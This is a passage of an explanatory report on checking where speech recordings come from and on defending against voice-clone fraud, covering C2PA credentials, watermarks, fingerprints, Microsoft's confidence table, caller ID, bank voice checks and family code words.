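C2PA uses the name "Durable Content Credentials" for a signed manifest combined with a watermark and a fingerprint. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*, the watermark holds a short identifier and a pointer to where the manifest is stored.

Suppose a radio station publishes the 30-second clip from the mayor's interview this way, and a social media site deletes the manifest. C2PA describes how a listener's software could recover it:

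1. Before publishing, the station's software hides the watermark in the clip and computes a fingerprint. It records both in the manifest, signs it and puts a copy in an online repository.
2. The site deletes the manifest inside the file and passes on the rest.
3. The listener's software finds the watermark, reads the identifier and sends it to the repository, which returns the manifest.
4. As an optional check, the software computes the clip's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the recovered manifest. A mismatch suggests that someone copied the watermark from another recording.
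5. If the software can't read the watermark, it can search the repository by fingerprint instead.

A newsroom can also use the method internally. If one of its older editing programs deletes manifests, the newsroom can watermark each clip on arrival, look up the manifest after editing and attach it to the finished version as part of the clip's history.

The lookup fails if the watermark is gone and the fingerprint no longer matches, or if the repository has shut down. The software also has to know which company's watermark to look for. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* proposes a second, open watermark to supply this information, much like the signpost in the EU's Code. However, Young and colleagues note that detection errors increase as a file collects more watermarks.

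A successful lookup can also mislead. If someone replaces one word in the clip, the watermark and fingerprint may both survive, and the listener would see the station's genuine manifest beside an altered recording. The hash would no longer match, but a harmless MP3 conversion also breaks the match, so a mismatch alone wouldn't show that the words had been changed.

Searching by fingerprint can also compromise privacy, since C2PA's lookup service allows people to upload the whole file. A journalist who uploaded a leaked recording to check it would give a copy to whoever runs the repository.

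### Use for recorded speech

C2PA keeps a register of the watermarks and fingerprints that software may use for these lookups. In November 2026 it had 57 entries, of which 19 watermarks and four fingerprints supported audio. The audio entries included Microsoft's version of WavMark, a service built on AudioSeal, and Adobe's HierMark. SynthID, Resemble AI's PerTh and ElevenLabs' watermark were missing, although they mark much of today's commercial AI speech.

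Only seven of the 23 audio entries list an address where software can look up a manifest, and one of those is a demonstration that signs with test certificates. Another uses an ordinary SHA-256 hash as its fingerprint, so it can't match a recompressed copy.

The register's clearest example for AI speech is AIDR Studio, which joined in October 2026. AIDR says it watermarks every speech clip it generates before signing it. The watermark's payload has 40 bits, 32 of which identify the clip, enough to distinguish about 4.3 billion clips.

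AIDR also says that the link to the manifest survives re-encoding, which is doubtful. It uses SilentCipher, an open watermark from Sony, without retraining it, and only 34% of SilentCipher marks survived MP3 compression in the test by Yao and colleagues. AIDR may use a different version of the software, but it should publish its own test.

Some other companies have only part of the combination for speech. OpenAI marks its audio with SynthID alone, so a ChatGPT speech clip has no manifest to recover. Deepdub, a dubbing company, uses signing without a watermark. It signs finished dubbing files but not the speech it streams to customers, because the streaming formats often have nowhere to put a manifest. Its file checker has a field for watermark results, but the field is reserved for future use and always reads "false". Resemble AI's *Resemble Watermarker* advertises both a watermark and C2PA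 signing.

Adobe already runs a lookup service, but its published instructions cover images. No public test shows how often lookups succeed for speech clips that have passed through social media.

### Microsoft's 60 cases

In their Microsoft study, Young and colleagues examined which combined results a checker can rely on. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the media on its own secure servers, uses all three methods, and keeps databases that link each watermark and fingerprint to a manifest.

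They listed what a check of each method could find, including the effects of attacks and server faults. A manifest, for example, can be present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, or absent. They combined the possible findings into a table of 60 cases and rated how much confidence each one justifies. They based the ratings on reasoning about known attacks, not on running files through detectors.

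Twenty cases are rated high confidence. In 16 of them, the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, and nothing else affects the rating. In the other four, the file's own manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match.

| What the check finds | Confidence | What Young and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest with a matching hash | High | Show it to the public |
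| Watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash matches | High | Show it to the public |
| Watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match | Low | Keep it for forensic specialists |
| Only the fingerprint matches | Lowest | Have a person review the match |
| No manifest, watermark or fingerprint match | None | Draw no conclusion about origin |

If a podcast host recompresses a speech clip, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The result drops to low confidence, and Young and colleagues advise against showing such results to ordinary listeners. A checker that followed their advice would therefore recover credentials for the public only when a site had deleted the manifest without changing the audio.

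Interviews recorded in the field are harder still. Young and colleagues consider high confidence out of reach for a conventional recorder that signs offline, because its owner may be able to change the software that writes the manifest. They want manufacturers to put signing inside protected hardware. Phones are closer to this than ordinary computers because their operating systems can detect whether the owner has bypassed built-in protections.

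The study covers audio, images and video, but all its illustrated attacks use images. Its specific remarks on audio are cautious and mostly in footnotes. One cites research that removed audio watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. Another describes fake audio as difficult to detect because languages, accents, voices, recording quality and compression vary so much. Young and colleagues also expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three methods even when companies use the best versions.

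Microsoft treats classifiers as a last resort for files with no usable marks. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives them a more regular role. It recommends signed metadata, a watermark, and forensic detection for audio that carries no mark, with fingerprints only where a reference database exists. The study drew on published research, a questionnaire and interviews with more than a dozen specialists. The Code of Practice made classifiers optional, which is closer to Microsoft's view.

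The two studies mostly address different problems. A company that checks its own output can require a valid manifest, but an investigator with a suspicious voicemail will usually find no marks and has little to try except a classifier. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own study's recommendations.

### When a signature and a watermark disagree

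Software checks a signature and a watermark separately, so both can pass even when they contradict each other about whether a file is AI-generated. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed this with 500 AI-generated images. Each had a watermark identifying it as synthetic and a validly signed manifest that described only human editing. The public Content Credentials checking page presented a sample image as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' certificate, which would not have appeared if the issuer had been a recognised one.

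Nemecek and colleagues knew of no checking service in use that compared the two results. They wrote a program that did, and it sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 whose two results contradicted each other.

That perfect score would probably not carry over to speech. The researchers used one very robust image watermark and controlled both the marking and the checking. Many speech watermarks don't survive a neural codec or re-recording, and once the watermark is lost, nothing contradicts the misleading manifest.

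A signature and an AI watermark can be compatible. If a station declares in its manifest that it used AI to remove traffic noise, as C2PA allows, a watermark from the noise-removal tool supports the manifest. The difficult cases are those where the manifest doesn't mention AI or the only warning comes from a classifier.

| What the checks find | Honest explanation | Dishonest explanation | What could settle it |
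|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature with no mention of AI, plus an AI watermark | An editing tool added the mark and nobody recorded the step | Someone signed a clone as a recording, or forged the mark to discredit a real one | The original recording and the AI company's logs |
| Watermark leads to a manifest, but the hash doesn't match | A website recompressed the clip | Someone changed a word or copied the mark from another clip | The publisher's own copy |
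| Valid signature and no watermark, but a classifier flags the clip | A false alarm, perhaps caused by a codec | Someone played a clone into a device that signs recordings | Witnesses, or other recordings of the same event |

The published plans differ on who should decide. Young and colleagues recommend that the software stop once it finds a valid manifest, without looking for a watermark. Their table gives high confidence to a file with a valid manifest even if its watermark leads to no known record. The table doesn't cover a file with a valid manifest and a watermark that leads to a record for different media, though they don't claim that it is complete.

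C2PA leaves the decision about whether to trust a file to the person looking at it. In one of its examples, an attacker damages the watermark in a journalist's audio recording, adds a new one and registers a false manifest for it. The listener looks up the new watermark, sees that the attacker, not the journalist, signed the manifest, and can make an "appropriate trust decision". This works only if the listener already knows whose recording it is, and someone who receives a forwarded clip often doesn't.

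Nemecek and colleagues want software to compare the results and flag any conflict. They also want C2PA to require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before issuing a manifest. This check would catch an AI watermark before the station signed the clip, while the producer could still explain it. Signing programs would need to read other companies' watermarks, which few speech detectors can do.

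Someone still has to interpret a flagged conflict. A newsroom can ask the station for the original recording and the AI company for its logs, but a member of the public usually can't. A public notice that the two records disagree would at least be more accurate than either result alone. None of these plans includes a test of whether listeners would understand such a notice.

### Signed caller ID, device checks and classifiers

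A phone company could check the caller's number with signed caller ID and the voice with a classifier, but combining the two checks helps only a little. In the earlier example of a call centre with 100,000 calls a day, the classifier had a 5% false positive rate, and only about one in 530 of its flags was correct.

In TransNexus' figures for August 2026, about 34% of calls had an A-level attestation. Suppose the same share of the centre's calls had one, and the centre ran the classifier only on the rest. Even if none of the clones had an A-level attestation, the classifier would flag about 3,300 genuine calls, and one in 350 flagged calls would be a clone. In practice, a fraudster can rent a number and get an A-level attestation, and the centre would then miss that clone.

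The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) suggests a stronger check on the caller's side, which could, for example, guarantee to a patient that a call from a doctor's office comes from the office's own device. It would also help banks, whose customers know which company should be calling. But it would confirm the device, not the voice, and it would not help with a call from a supposed relative who claims to have borrowed a stranger's phone.

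The FTC also suggests detection software that runs on the phone and warns the owner during the call. This would keep the audio off other companies' servers, which matters because people in the scam-warning study worried most about software listening to their calls. Like any other classifier, it would raise false alarms, and the owner would have no fraud department to investigate them.

### Voice checks at banks

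Some banks use the customer's voice as a password. The software compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, and a good clone can pass this check. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard, a technology site, that an AI copy of his voice had got him into his account on Lloyds Bank's automated phone line. The line also asked for his date of birth, which is rarely secret. This was one test on one account, and the bank may have improved its system since.

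Young and colleagues say that voice matching and clone detection can help when a bank combines them with strong authentication, such as a second factor. For example, the bank could ask the customer to approve the request in its app. Even a fraudster with a perfect voice clone would then need the customer's phone or login.

This also makes a classifier's false alarms quicker to resolve. Checking the call centre's 5,000 false alarms by hand would take staff more than 400 hours a day. If approving a request in the app took 20 seconds, approving all 5,000 would take about 28 hours, and no customer would have to be told that they sounded fake. The bank could also require approval for every large transfer, and then it wouldn't need the classifier for those calls.

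### Call-backs, code words and challenge questions

Families don't have a bank's systems, so the official advice to them relies on habits instead of technology. In December 2024 the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word or phrase with their family, and to hang up on anyone claiming to call from a bank or other organisation, look up its number and call that number. The FBI gave no figures on how much fraud either habit prevents, so the case for both is based on how they work.

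A call-back doesn't rely on anything the caller controls, including the voice, the story and the number on the screen. It fails if the real person doesn't answer, and a fraudster can explain that in advance by saying that the phone is broken. The family then has to try someone else who would know where the relative is. At a company, a call-back works best as a rule for every large payment, because an employee may not want to seem suspicious of a senior manager. The Arup employee in Hong Kong could have called the chief financial officer on a number from the company's directory.

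A code word tests what the caller knows, so a clone of a daughter's voice doesn't help a fraudster who has never heard the word. But people may forget the word in a panic, or accept a caller's excuse for not giving it. If a parent blurts it out ("is it pineapple?"), the family needs a new one.

Challenge questions do the same job without preparation. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had become suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This is a good example of a question whose answer isn't online. However, people who asked a question and were still fooled are less likely to make the news.

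Another kind of challenge tests the voice itself. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal and colleagues tested speaking tasks that cloning software handles badly. On a balanced set of difficult clips, listeners were right about 73% of the time alone and about 85% when software also warned them. The software alone was right about 88% of the time. These results come from recordings, and newer cloning systems may manage the tasks better. A question about a shared memory should stay useful longer, since better speech generation doesn't give a fraudster the answer.

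The FTC judged entries to its Voice Cloning Challenge partly on how much they reduced the burden on consumers. Call-backs and code words put all the work on the person being called, just when the caller is trying hardest to rush them. But they cost nothing, they also work against human impressionists, and a family can start using them today.
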